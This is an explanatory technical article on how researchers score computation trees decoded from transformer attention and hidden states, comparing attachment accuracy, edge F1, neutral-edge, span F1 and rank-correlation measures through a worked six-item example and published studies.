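# Scoring computation trees recovered from transformers: measures, baselines and partial matches

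## What is compared: the decoded tree and the reference tree

A computation tree shows how a calculation or a proof arrives at its result. The leaves are the inputs, and each other node is a result that follows from the nodes directly below it. In the tree for 2 + 3 × 3, one node holds the product, 9, and the root, at the top, holds the sum, 11. Researchers have tried to read such trees out of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. They compare the decoded tree, which they read out of the network, with a reference tree, which shows the correct procedure, and report how well the two match. Researchers have to build both trees, and several decisions they make before applying any measure affect the score.

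### Where a tree could show up inside a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers, punctuation marks) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, the token's hidden state. A stack of layers revises these hidden states one layer at a time. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, set out the mechanism. From the hidden state of each token i, a head computes three vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The attention weight from token i to token j is then

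αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

The weights from token i to every token, including itself, add up to 1, and the head's output for token i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The base version of BERT, the language model that Clark and colleagues examined, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 square tables of weights for a single sentence. BERT reads in both directions. Models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, read from left to right, using a mask that sets every weight towards a later token to zero.

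A table of attention weights between pairs of tokens looks much like a table of candidate links in a tree. The resemblance has some basis, because attention is the only route between tokens. If a model works out 3 × 3 before it adds 2, it has to combine information from the two 3s before it brings in the 2. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) motivates the search for such a tree on the grounds that a right answer looks the same whether the model went through the steps or recalled the answer from its training text.

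In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA 3.2-3B arithmetic expressions such as "2 + 3 * 3 =" and translated the hidden state at each layer into the model's vocabulary to see whether the intermediate result, here 9, appeared. It appeared in 2,799 of the 4,401 prompts that the model answered correctly, about 63.6%. In the rest, the model may have computed the answer another way, or the intermediate result may have been present in a form that this translation misses.

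A much smaller model provides firmer evidence that a transformer can run a tree-shaped procedure. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network, with one head per layer, to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a given leaf. The network starts at the goal and climbs one level per layer. To test this account, they replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. Performance stayed close to its original level for paths of up to five steps. The network was trained only on this task, so the finding shows what is possible in a transformer but not what a large language model does with a word problem.

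Researchers also look in the hidden states, using a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a hidden state while the model itself stays unchanged. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues trained one to predict, from the hidden state at an operator sign, whether that operator is evaluated first or second, and it was right on every test case. But a probe for a computed value may be picking up copies of the inputs. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) compared prompts that differ in a single token and found that every token it varied, even an irrelevant colour word, leaves a trace in the hidden state just before the answer. A failed probe can also mislead. An ordinary probe identified a digit from the question in only 12% to 27% of cases, where chance is 10%, even though the digit was demonstrably present at that position.

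### Spans, links and graphs

The same example is used for every measure and baseline that follows. It has six inputs, a to f, and the reference tree is (((a b)(c d))(e f)). This is the shape of the calculation ((a + b) × (c + d)) − (e + f) with the operators omitted. The decoded tree is ((a b)(c (d (e f)))).

Each of the two trees can be written with brackets as a set of nested spans. A span is the unbroken stretch of inputs under one inner node, so the reference tree has the spans a–b, c–d, a–d, e–f and a–f. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) defines a binary tree similarly, by splitting the whole sequence in two at some point and then splitting each part the same way until only single items remain.

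Attention connects tokens, though, and tokens are only the leaves of the tree. To compare the tree with a table of attention weights, we need links between the items themselves, where every item except the root has one other item as its parent. This means assigning each inner node to an item. The convention here is to store each result at the last item of its span, because in a left-to-right model only that item can attend to all the others in the span. In the reference tree, the result of (a b) is stored at b, which gives the link a-b, and the result of (c d) is stored at d, which gives c-d. The result of combining those two is also stored at d, which gives b-d. Then e joins f, which gives e-f, and the last step brings d's result to f, which gives d-f.

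| Item | Parent in the reference tree | Parent in the decoded tree |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | b |
| b | d | f |
| c | d | f |
| d | f | f |
| e | f | f |
| f | none (root) | none (root) |

The reference links are therefore a-b, b-d, c-d, d-f and e-f, and the decoded links are a-b, b-f, c-f, d-f and e-f. The conversion loses no information, because every parent stands to the right of its children, so we can rebuild the brackets by merging each item with its children in turn, nearest first. In the decoded tree, f merges with e, then d, then c, and finally with b, which has already merged with a.

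Findings by Brinkmann and colleagues partly support the assumption that a model keeps a result at the last item of a span. Their input lists the links of the tree as pairs of tokens. After the first layer, a probe could recover a pair from its later token with an F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) of 1.00, against 0.19 from the earlier one. The mask explains the difference, because it prevents the earlier token from attending to the later one. But the same network also keeps partial paths at commas and other tokens that have no further use, which no rule about spans would predict.

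Work on larger models gives more reason for doubt. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied sums of the form A + B + C in Llama-3-8B. They blocked all information from passing between tokens for roughly the first half of the layers, then let only the final token look at the others, for two layers. The reduced network still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model solves, although it could not add A and B at the position of B. This shows that the model can do without storage at B, but not that the intact model never uses it. Merin studied two-step problems that the model answers directly. He replaced the hidden states at all positions between the equation of the sub-answer and the token before the answer. The answer changed to what a stored sub-answer would predict in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, whereas the same replacement at an operand's own token changed it in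 88% to 90%. The storage rule is therefore best treated as a convention for turning spans into links in the same way for both trees. A good score on those links is not evidence that the model keeps its results at those items.

Some procedures do not fit a tree because they use a result more than once. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, give an example from ProofWriter, a collection of small logic puzzles in plain English. From "Fiona is green" it follows that she is young. Green and young together make her smart, smart makes her red, and green and red together make her nice, which is the conclusion to prove. "Fiona is green" feeds three later steps, so it has three parents. The right structure is a directed acyclic graph, in which links have a direction and form no cycles, and a node can have any number of parents. Six links join these five statements, where a tree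 would have four. The depth of a node also depends on how it is defined, since "Fiona is green" is one step from the conclusion by the shortest path and four by the longest. Zhong and colleagues use the longest path because the shortest relies on a rule that needs more than green alone. To force this structure into a tree, a researcher can copy the shared statement three times or drop two of its links, and either choice changes what a decoder has to find.

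### Decoders: from numbers to a tree

A decoder is the rule that turns attention weights or hidden states into a tree. The simplest decoder links each word to the word it attends to most. Clark and colleagues applied this rule to every head of BERT, trying it in both directions, parent to child and child to parent. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) did the same in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* They point out that the links need not form a tree or even be connected. For example, if word *a* attends most to word *b* and *b* attends most to *a*, neither links to any other word.

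In a left-to-right model the rule has to be reversed, because under the storage convention a's parent is b, which comes later, so a cannot attend to it. The decoder instead picks, as each item's parent, the later item that attends to it most. The result is always a tree, because every item but the last gets exactly one parent and all parents lie to the right. However, the reversed rule is biased towards linking neighbours. Suppose that the input consists only of the items and that attention is perfectly even. The item in position j then gives a weight of 1/j to itself and to each item before it, so the later item that attends most to any given item is its right-hand neighbour. The decoder therefore returns the adjacent chain, a-b, b-c, c-d and so on, even though the model has computed nothing.

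A maximum spanning tree avoids closed pairs because its links are chosen together. Of all the trees that connect the items, it is the one with the greatest total link weight. Htut and colleagues computed it with the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm and gave the algorithm the true root of each sentence, a small advantage that they acknowledge. In the running example the root is always f, so supplying it would give no advantage. *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (2021) ran the same algorithm on each of the 144 heads of multilingual BERT. It first multiplied each weight by the weight in the opposite direction, because a given head might attend from parent to child or from child to parent. This doesn't work with a left-to-right model, where one of the two weights is always zero. *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* (2023)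 instead averages the attention between all tokens of two stretches of dialogue, rules out backward links, and then looks for the best tree.

Top-down splitting produces spans by cutting the sentence at the largest gap between neighbouring words, then repeating the cut within each part. To measure the gaps, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, used the distance between the two words' hidden states or between their rows of attention weights, on the assumption that words of one phrase attend to similar places. *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022) gives the procedure in a few lines of pseudocode. With invented distances of 0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 for the five gaps from a|b to e|f, the first cut falls between b and c, the next between c and d, and the next between d and e. The result is ((a b)(c (d (e f)))), the decoded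 tree of the example. If the gap between d and e is 1.0 instead of 0.5, the same rule returns the reference tree. Any five numbers give some binary tree, even if they are noise. An older variant of the rule always groups the item after a cut with everything to its right. Kim and colleagues avoided it because earlier work had shown that it favours right-branching trees, which split off the first item at every step.

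Murty and colleagues also split from the top down, but they score whole spans. They compute each span's vector twice, once in its sentence and once with attention to the surrounding words masked out, and look for the tree whose span vectors change least, because a vector computed only from the span's own words should not depend on the words around it. The resulting tree describes how the network behaves, and they say explicitly that it leaves open whether the attention patterns themselves look like a tree.

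Unlike these rules, a trained probe learns from reference trees. Clark and colleagues' simplest probe learns two numbers, wₖ and uₖ, for each head k, and sets the probability that word i is the parent of word j proportional to exp(Σₖ (wₖ αᵢⱼ + uₖ αⱼᵢ)), where α is the attention weight in head k. Zhong and colleagues work from hidden states and train three linear probes, which predict how deep a node lies, how far apart two nodes are and whether a direct link joins them. To assemble the graph, they point every possible link from the shallower node to the deeper one and take the deepest node as the conclusion. Every other node gets its most probable outgoing link. They then add any other link whose predicted probability is above one threshold and whose predicted distance is below another, with both thresholds tuned on separate examples. Trained probes can combine many weak signals that a single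 head would not reveal, but they can also learn regularities of the reference trees themselves, so their scores need stricter controls.

### MechanisticProbe

Hou and colleagues designed their method, MechanisticProbe, for reasoning problems in which a model sees a set of statements, some of them useless, and has to answer a question. For LLaMA and an input of 100 tokens, the full record of attention contains millions of weights, far too many to search for a tree. So they kept only the attention from the last token, whose hidden state produces the answer, and averaged it over all heads in a layer. This leaves one number per layer for each input token.

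A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by the labels of the most similar known cases, uses these numbers to select the useful statements and then assign each a height in the tree, with leaves at 0. These two steps correspond to the two factors in P(G | A) = P(V | A) · P(G | V, A), where G is the tree, V its nodes and A the simplified attention. Hou and colleagues chose a classifier without trained parameters to limit how much of the task the probe could learn by itself.

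They applied the method to three tasks:

- **The k-th smallest number.** GPT-2, fine-tuned separately for each k from 1 to 8, reads 16 numbers and outputs the k-th smallest. The k smallest numbers are the useful ones, and the answer is the root. In the list 14, 3, 8, 21, 5 with k = 3, the classifier should select 3, 5 and 8 and put 8 on top.
- **ProofWriter.** LLaMA, in its version with 7 billion parameters, reads facts and rules and judges whether a statement is true. Hou and colleagues tested it both with four worked examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning.
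- **ARC.** The same model, with four worked examples, answers multiple-choice science questions from school exams. They used a subset of around 1,000 questions for which other researchers had already written out reasoning trees.

Heights are enough to determine these trees because each tree has several leaves but only one node at every height above 0. Every leaf must belong to the node at height 1, that node must belong to the node at height 2, and so on upwards. Heights are not enough in the running example. Its reference tree has three nodes at height 1, (a b), (c d) and (e f), but a different tree, ((a b)((c d)(e f))), has the same number of nodes at every height. Attention from the last token has a similar limit, since it shows how much f draws on each item but contains no weight between a and b.

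MechanisticProbe thus labels statements but does not predict the links between them. Its scores, which were high for fine-tuned GPT-2, measure how many labels are correct. They indicate how well the whole tree was recovered only when the tree has this chain-like form.

### What to settle before scoring

Researchers have to decide which tokens and statements count as nodes. In the running example, the operators and brackets do not, though a model attends to them like any other token. Special tokens cause the most serious problem. Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to the separator token that marks the end of a text. If that token were a candidate, a strongest-attention decoder would make it the parent of a large share of the words. Htut and colleagues, like most others, therefore delete its row and column before decoding. Left-to-right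 models tend to direct much of their attention to the first token instead, and Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking this attention inside the model ruins its performance. Researchers can still remove the first token from the table afterwards. The remaining weights in each row then no longer add up to 1, and rescaling them affects any decoder that compares weights from different rows.

The definition of a node also varies between reference trees, even in two studies of the same dataset. For a proof that uses the fact "Erin is cold" and the rules "If someone is cold then they are rough" and "If someone is rough then they are white", Hou and colleagues use these three statements as the nodes. Zhong and colleagues treat the rules as links, and their nodes are "Erin is cold", "Erin is rough" and "Erin is white". Both graphs describe the same proof and have three nodes, but the only node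 they share is "Erin is cold".

When the data includes no proof, the reference depends on who or what writes it. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Zhong and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 mini extract the graph from each worked solution, with instructions to state results as sentences and leave out raw equations and unstated background facts. For the programming problems of TACO, they derived the graph from a reference program. In that graph, each statement depends on the lines that produced its variables and on the loops and conditions around it, or on earlier statements when no more specific dependency exists. This fallback adds some links only because of line order, so a decoder that tends to link neighbouring statements will get credit for them.

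The next step is to map tokens to nodes. When BERT's vocabulary splits a word into pieces, Clark and colleagues sum the attention to the pieces and average the attention from them, so that each word's weights still sum to 1. Htut and colleagues sum in both directions. For whole statements, Hou and colleagues average over the statement's tokens and take the maximum over the question's tokens, while Zhong and colleagues average hidden states. Summing favours long statements. If a ten-token statement receives a weight of 0.02 on each token and a two-token statement receives 0.08 on each, the long one has the larger sum (0.20 against 0.16) but the short one has the larger average (0.08 against 0.02). A decoder that picks the parent with the strongest attention would choose a different one in each case.

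The hardest decision is how to handle problems with more than one valid tree. In Erin's case, a reasoner can go from cold to rough and from rough to white, or can first merge the two rules into "If someone is cold then they are white" and apply that to Erin. Hou and colleagues could not know which route LLaMA would follow. They removed every ProofWriter example with several annotated trees or with loops, and of the rest they analysed only trees of depth 0 or 1, which make up about 70% of the data. This leaves a single reference tree for each problem, but it also removes the multi-step proofs for which a tree would be most informative. At depth 0, the only thing left to find is which statements are useful. In the running example, (((a b)(c d))(e f)) is likewise stipulated to be the only correct tree, although a sum of six numbers can be grouped correctly in many ways.

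## Attachment accuracy and edge F1: scoring the links

Attachment accuracy is the share of items that have the same parent in the decoded tree as in the reference tree. In the running example, a, d and e have the right parents, but the decoded tree attaches b and c to f instead of d. Three of the five links are correct, so the attachment accuracy is 0.6.

The measure comes from research on parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Parsing researchers often also count the root by attaching it to an artificial node outside the sentence. Both trees in the example have f as their root, so counting the root would raise the score to 4/6, or 0.67.

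The undirected version counts a link as correct if the reference tree joins the same two items, whichever of them is the parent. Researchers need it when a decoder produces links without a direction. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, trained a probe to predict how many links separate two words in the grammatical tree. They then joined the words of each sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance. These links have no direction because distance is the same both ways. The undirected accuracy was 82.5% for layer 15 of BERT-large. In the running example, the undirected score is 0.6, the same as the directed score, because every link in both trees has its parent on the right.

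Root accuracy is the share of examples in which the decoder finds the right root. Hewitt and Manning trained another probe to predict each word's depth and took the shallowest word as the root, a method that was right in up to 90.1% of sentences. The storage convention in the running example always puts the root last, so root accuracy is 1 for any model, trained or not, and is not worth reporting.

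### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of decoded links that are correct, and recall is the share of reference links that the decoder found. If Ê is the set of decoded links and E the set of reference links, then

precision = |Ê ∩ E| / |Ê|

recall = |Ê ∩ E| / |E|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A tree over n items has n − 1 links, so if both trees cover the same items, precision and recall have the same denominator. Precision, recall, F1 and attachment accuracy are then all the same number, and reporting one of them is enough.

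Attachment accuracy and edge F1 differ once the two trees have different nodes. Suppose the decoder treats the minus sign in the example as an item and attaches it to f. The decoded tree now has six links, of which three are correct. Precision falls to 0.5, recall stays at 0.6, and F1 is 0.55. Universal Dependencies' *Evaluation*, the scoring rules for a 2018 parsing contest, counts a link as correct only if both of its ends match nodes in the reference. The same rules give a whole test set a score of zero if the output contains a cycle or a sentence with several roots. The strongest-attention decoder of Clark and colleagues could score zero under this rule because it can link two words to each other, which forms a cycle.

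### How conventions change the score

The figure of 0.6 depends on storing each result at the last item of its span. Suppose a researcher instead stores results at the first item of each span in both trees. In the reference tree, a is then the parent of b, c and e; c is the parent of d; and e is the parent of f. The decoded tree is the same except that it attaches e to d. Four of the five links are correct, so the score rises to 0.8, although the brackets of both trees have not changed.

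A model may also gather the information it needs at a token that is not one of the items. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) probed the hidden state at an equals sign, just before the model fills in a variable's value. The probe could recover the earlier value on which the new one depends, but not the other values in the text. A decoder that uses only attention between the operands would miss such a link.

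Filler tokens can change the score even more. The calculation ((a + b) × (c + d)) − (e + f) has five operators. Suppose a researcher counts these fillers as items, and both the decoder and the reference attach each one to the next input on its right. That adds five correct links, and the score rises from 3/5 to 8/10. If the reference instead attaches each operator to the input on its left, all five links are errors and the score falls to 3/10. Parsing evaluations differ on whether to count punctuation. One of the three main Universal Dependencies scores includes it, while the other two leave it out, as Hewitt and Manning do. For computation trees, leaving fillers out is safer because their attachment is a convention unrelated to the order of the steps.

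### The neutral-edge measure

Parsing researchers have long dealt with links whose direction is arbitrary. Linguists disagree, for example, about whether "to" or "eat" is the parent in "to eat". Schwartz, Abend and colleagues (2011) measured how much such choices affect scores in *Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation*. They took three parsers trained on text without reference trees and changed at most 18 of their several thousand parameters to reverse the direction of a few disputed link types. Attachment accuracy rose by 9.3 to 15.1 points.

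Undirected scoring removes only part of this effect, because reversing a link also changes a neighbouring one. In the reference tree of the running example, a's parent is b and b's parent is d. If a decoder finds the right grouping but keeps the result of (a b) at a, then b's parent becomes a and a's parent becomes d. Undirected scoring accepts the link between a and b but rejects the one between a and d, which is not in the reference tree.

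Schwartz and colleagues therefore proposed the neutral-edge measure. It counts an item as correctly attached if its decoded parent is its parent, child or grandparent in the reference tree. In the case just described, b's decoded parent is its child and a's decoded parent is its grandparent, so both count. The reference tree always stores results at the last item. The table shows scores on the three measures for the decoded tree and for two correct trees that store their results elsewhere.

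| Tree scored | Directed | Undirected | Neutral-edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded tree | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Correct tree, with the result of (a b) at a | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Correct tree, with every result at the first item | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The neutral-edge measure gives the wrong tree a perfect score. The decoded tree attaches b and c to f, their grandparent in the reference tree, and the measure counts a link to a grandparent as correct whether or not any link has been reversed. In the grammatical cases Schwartz and colleagues had in mind, a link to the grandparent typically arises because the direction of a link is disputed. In a computation tree, it can mean that an intermediate result is missing, here the product of a + b and c + d. The last row shows the opposite failure, in which a tree with the right grouping scores only 0.6 because its results are all stored at the other end.

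Schwartz and colleagues recommend reporting the neutral-edge score alongside attachment accuracy, since some directions matter. For computation trees, converting both trees to links by the same rule is a better remedy. Schwartz and colleagues also scored two accepted sets of reference trees for the same sentences against each other, and got an attachment accuracy of 85.6%, an undirected accuracy of 90.3% and a neutral-edge score of 95.3%. This check carries over more easily to computation trees. A researcher with two defensible reference trees for each problem can use it to find out how much disagreement comes from convention alone.

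### Graphs with reused results

When a proof uses a result more than once, the reference may have more links than any tree over the same statements. In Zhong and colleagues' example about Fiona, six links join the five statements from "green" to "nice", but a tree over them has only four. If all four are correct, precision is 1 and recall is 4/6, so F1 is 0.8. A decoder that allows only one parent per item therefore cannot score above 0.8 on this part of the proof.

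A single attention head has a similar limit if it concentrates on one token at a time. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) therefore trains several heads together so that each can learn a different link of the same node. The decoder then has to determine how many links to keep, and edge F1 becomes more informative than accuracy because it also counts extra links.

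Zhong and colleagues built their method, Reasoning DAG Probing (DAG is short for directed acyclic graph), for such cases. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the full problem followed by one statement from the proof, without any worked solution. The average hidden state over the statement's tokens is the node's vector, z.
2. The depth probe multiplies z by a single learned list of weights to give each node a score. It trains on pairs of nodes one level apart in the same graph, and its error shrinks as the deeper node's score rises above the other's. It learns the order of the nodes rather than their exact depths.
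3. The distance probe and the adjacency probe both start from |zᵤ − zᵥ|, the absolute difference between two nodes' vectors. The distance probe trains only on pairs that a directed path connects, because two statements in separate branches have no defined distance. The adjacency probe gives the probability of a direct link.
4. The absolute difference is the same for u and v as for v and u, so neither of these probes can supply a direction. The direction comes from the depth scores, which also rules out cycles.
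5. The decoder keeps each node's most probable outgoing link and adds any others that pass the thresholds for probability and distance. These thresholds are the ones that give the best reconstruction on development data.

Zhong and colleagues then compute edge precision, recall and F1 for each graph and average them over the test set. Edges are directed, so a link between the right two nodes counts as an error if the depth probe puts them in the wrong order.

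### Why recall runs above precision

Zhong and colleagues found that recall stays above precision at every layer of the language model Qwen3-14B. Both measures have the number of correct links as their numerator, so for a single graph, recall is higher exactly when the decoded graph has more links than the reference. The decoder finds many of the true dependencies but also adds links that are not in the proof.

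Tuning the thresholds for F1 can produce this pattern. In the same part of the Fiona proof, suppose the depth order is right and each node's most probable link leads to the next statement. The four resulting links (green to young, young to smart, smart to red, and red to nice) are all correct. With strict thresholds, the decoder outputs only these four, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.8. Looser thresholds might add the two missing links from green, along with two false ones, from young to red and from smart to nice. Precision would fall to 0.75, but recall would rise to 1 and F1 to 0.86, so tuning for F1 would choose the graph with the two false links.

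In one test case with six true links, the decoder finds up to four at layer 8, but it also proposes many false links because the nodes have such similar predicted depths. It finds five at both layer 15 and layer 22, but by layer 22 it proposes few false links. The improvement between those two layers is therefore almost entirely in precision, and recall alone would not show it. By layer 28 the decoder no longer finds the longest true link and again proposes several false ones.

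The low precision is the more serious problem for a reader who wants to know which steps a model combined. An extra link suggests a dependency that is not in the proof, and the reader cannot tell it from a correct link using the decoded graph alone. High recall with low precision is enough to show that the hidden states carry information about the proof, but the individual links remain unreliable.

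### Edge scores in other work

Edge F1 is now common in work on AI agents, where the nodes are often messages or searches. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) trace a claim in a conversation back to the messages it depends on. They average attention over all layers and heads, pick the earlier messages with the strongest attention, and repeat the search from each of those. They score whole sentences rather than tokens to avoid spikes of attention on punctuation. For each message, they keep the candidate links that score at least 85% as high as the strongest. A threshold of 100% would generally leave only a single chain.

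They also report node F1, which measures whether the right messages are in the graph, regardless of how they are linked. With attention from Llama-3.1-8B, node F1 was 81.4% and edge F1 was 72.1% on one set of conversations. On a longer and harder set, node F1 was 67.8% and edge F1 was 52.5%. The gap between the two scores comes from wrong or missing links between messages the method did find. MechanisticProbe labels statements without linking them, so it can only be scored on nodes.

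Some of the correct links in these graphs come from a fixed rule rather than from attention. When the search reaches the output of a tool, such as a flight database, the rule links it to the message that called the tool. Tang and colleagues tested this rule separately and found that it accounts for a third to a half of the gain in edge F1 over a search that stops after one step. In the longer conversations, GPT-4.1 had written the assistant's messages and Llama only read them, so Llama's attention cannot be a record of how they were written. A similar caution applies to *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025), which compares attention with the links of a graph that the model receives as input. Models that learned their attention freely had an F1 below 4%, while those with a built-in bias towards the graph had an F1 between 28% and 86%.

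The quality of the reference also limits what edge F1 can show. Language models produced the reference graphs for *Tokengeist*, and Tang and colleagues describe their scores as agreement with an annotation standard rather than with the model's internal causes. *SearchAtlas* (2026), which studies how an AI agent's searches build on one another, suggests how large the error in such a standard can be. Four automatic methods of drawing the graphs reached an edge F1 of 0.814 to 0.860 against 100 human-adjudicated graphs. If a machine-made reference is only about that accurate, a decoded graph with an F1 of 0.85 against it may be nearly as good as the reference can measure.

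Edge scoring also applies to graphs that a model is asked to write out. In *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had to reconstruct the dependencies in a topology proof. It found most of them but invented several for one clause and gave no derivation for another. Such a score measures how well the model can describe a proof, but it does not measure the attention or hidden states behind the answer.

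### Averaging over links or over examples

A score for a whole test set can give equal weight to every link or to every example. Suppose a test set consists of the running example, with 3 of 5 links correct, and a longer problem with 18 of 20 correct. The accuracy is 21/25, or 0.84, when averaged over links, and (0.6 + 0.9)/2, or 0.75, when averaged over examples. Averaging over links lets long problems dominate the score, but averaging over examples gives a two-step proof as much weight as a ten-step one. Zhong and colleagues average over graphs, as does *SearchAtlas*.

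With graphs, the overall F1 can also depend on whether it is computed before or after averaging, which many papers describe only briefly. If one graph has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and another has the reverse, each has an F1 of 0.67, and so does their average. Computing F1 from the average precision and average recall, both 0.75, gives 0.75.

Either average can hide large differences between kinds of link. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, split the undirected accuracy of a structural probe by grammatical relation. The probe did best on relations with a small, fixed vocabulary, such as the link between "was" and "eaten" in a passive sentence. It did worst on links between whole clauses, such as "burned" and "forgot" in a sentence about cookies that burned because someone forgot them. The distance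 between the linked words explains part of the difference. So does the variety of words that can serve as parent, with accuracy lower where the variety is greater. Frequency does not explain the difference, since some relations of similar frequency had very different scores. The pattern held across five models, including BERT and GPT-2.

The same breakdown is possible for computation trees. In the running example, three reference links join two inputs (a-b, c-d and e-f) and two join intermediate results (b-d and d-f). The decoded tree has two of the input links and one of the result links. Over many examples, a decoder that gets the links between neighbouring inputs right and all the higher links wrong could still have a fairly high average score, even though the links between results are what make a calculation multi-step.

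### Rank correlations of depth and distance

Some studies measure whether the predicted depths, or the predicted distances between nodes, are in the right order, rather than scoring links. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Hewitt and Manning compute it within each sentence, average over sentences of the same length, and then average over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

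Depth is the looser of the two measures. In the running example, the depths of a to f are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 in the reference tree and 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 in the decoded tree. Their rank correlation is 0.87, well above the 0.6 for links. The correlation can even reach 1 when most of the links are wrong, because a node's depth doesn't determine which node one level up is its parent. For example, a tree that attaches a to c, b and c to e, and d and e to f has every item at its correct depth, but only two of its five links are correct.

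Distances contain more information. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that the order of all the distances is enough to recover the tree, but only if that order is exact. The running example has 15 pairs of items and only five links, so most of the distances in the correlation are between items that are not directly connected. In Hewitt and Manning's experiments, word vectors without any information about context reached a distance correlation of 0.44 but recovered only 26.8% of the links.

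The reverse also happens. If a probe predicts a distance of 1 for each of the five linked pairs in the example and 2 for every other pair, the decoder recovers the whole tree, but the correlation over the 15 pairs is only 0.86. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found this kind of disagreement when they compared Hewitt and Manning's structural probe with a simple parser that had the same parameters but was trained on whole trees rather than on distances. On the hidden states of multilingual BERT, the parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, including 11.1 percentage points more in English, but the structural probe had the better distance correlation in all nine. When they recomputed the distances from the decoded trees, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006. They tentatively recommend the link score, partly because researchers understand it better.

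*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) looks for the structure of reasoning in the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter model, but reports only correlations. It uses Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves as well as their order. On GSM8K, the best correlations were 0.49 for depth and 0.29 for distance. On two kinds of question about explicitly given trees, they were 0.91 for depth and 0.37 for distance. The hidden states evidently contain information about a node's depth, but with distances recovered this poorly, the depth correlations give little reason to expect that a decoder could find the right parents.

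## Span F1: scoring the groupings

Attachment accuracy depends on where a researcher assumes the model stores each result. Span F1 needs no such assumption, because it compares only which inputs the two trees group together. A decoded span is correct if the reference tree has a span with the same first and last item. Precision, recall and F1 work as they do for links. If D is the set of decoded spans and R the set of reference spans, F1 simplifies to

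F1 = 2 · |D ∩ R| / (|D| + |R|)

In the running example, the reference spans are a–b, c–d, a–d and e–f, and the decoded spans are a–b, e–f, d–f and c–f. Both trees also have a–f, the whole input, which researchers usually leave out because every tree has it. The trees share a–b and e–f, so F1 is 2/4, or 0.5. Counting the whole input raises it to 3/5, or 0.6. Neither score changes if the researcher stores results at the first item of each span instead of the last, although doing so raised the attachment accuracy of the same two trees from 0.6 to 0.8.

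A binary tree over n items has n − 1 inner nodes, so it has n − 2 spans if the whole input is not counted. If both trees are binary, precision, recall and F1 are therefore equal, as with links.

### From PARSEVAL to evalb

By around 1990, several teams had written computer grammars of English that grouped words so differently that nobody could compare them. *A Procedure for Quantitatively Comparing the Syntactic Coverage of English Grammars* (Black, Abney and colleagues, 1991) showed how little nine of these grammars had in common. In a sentence about a retired baseball player, the only groups all nine agreed on were "a batting coach" and "as a batting coach".

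Their solution, called PARSEVAL, ignores the names of the groups and compares only their boundaries. It first deletes material that grammars treat differently, such as auxiliary verbs, "not", possessive endings and punctuation. It then removes every pair of brackets around a single word and compares the remaining brackets with those of a hand-made tree. For "the prospect of cutting back spending", the hand-made tree has four groups and the tree under test has five. They share three, so recall is 3/4 and precision is 3/5. Black and colleagues reported the two separately. F1, the preferred measure in later papers, would be 0.67.

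They also counted crossing brackets, which are groups that overlap a reference group without either containing the other. One of the two wrong groups, "cutting back", fits inside the reference group "cutting back spending", so it does not cross. The other, "prospect of cutting back spending", crosses a reference group because it separates "prospect" from "the". In the running example, both wrong spans cross, because c–f overlaps a–d, and d–f overlaps both a–d and c–d. Every wrong span crosses when the reference is binary, since any span added to a binary tree would cross one already there. The count is more useful when some reference nodes have three or more children, because it then separates spans that contradict the reference from spans that only add detail.

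Most parsing papers compute the score with evalb, by Satoshi Sekine and Michael Collins. In a 2006 guide on the wiki of ÚFAL, a linguistics institute in Prague, Dan Zeman points out that people call its output PARSEVAL even though it skips many of the original deletions. As usually configured, evalb also requires the labels of two groups to match. If the two trees have different words, it drops the whole sentence from the evaluation. Zeman found a sentence that was dropped because the reference tagged a single quotation mark as punctuation and the parser tagged it as a possessive ending, which left one version with 19 words and the other with 20.

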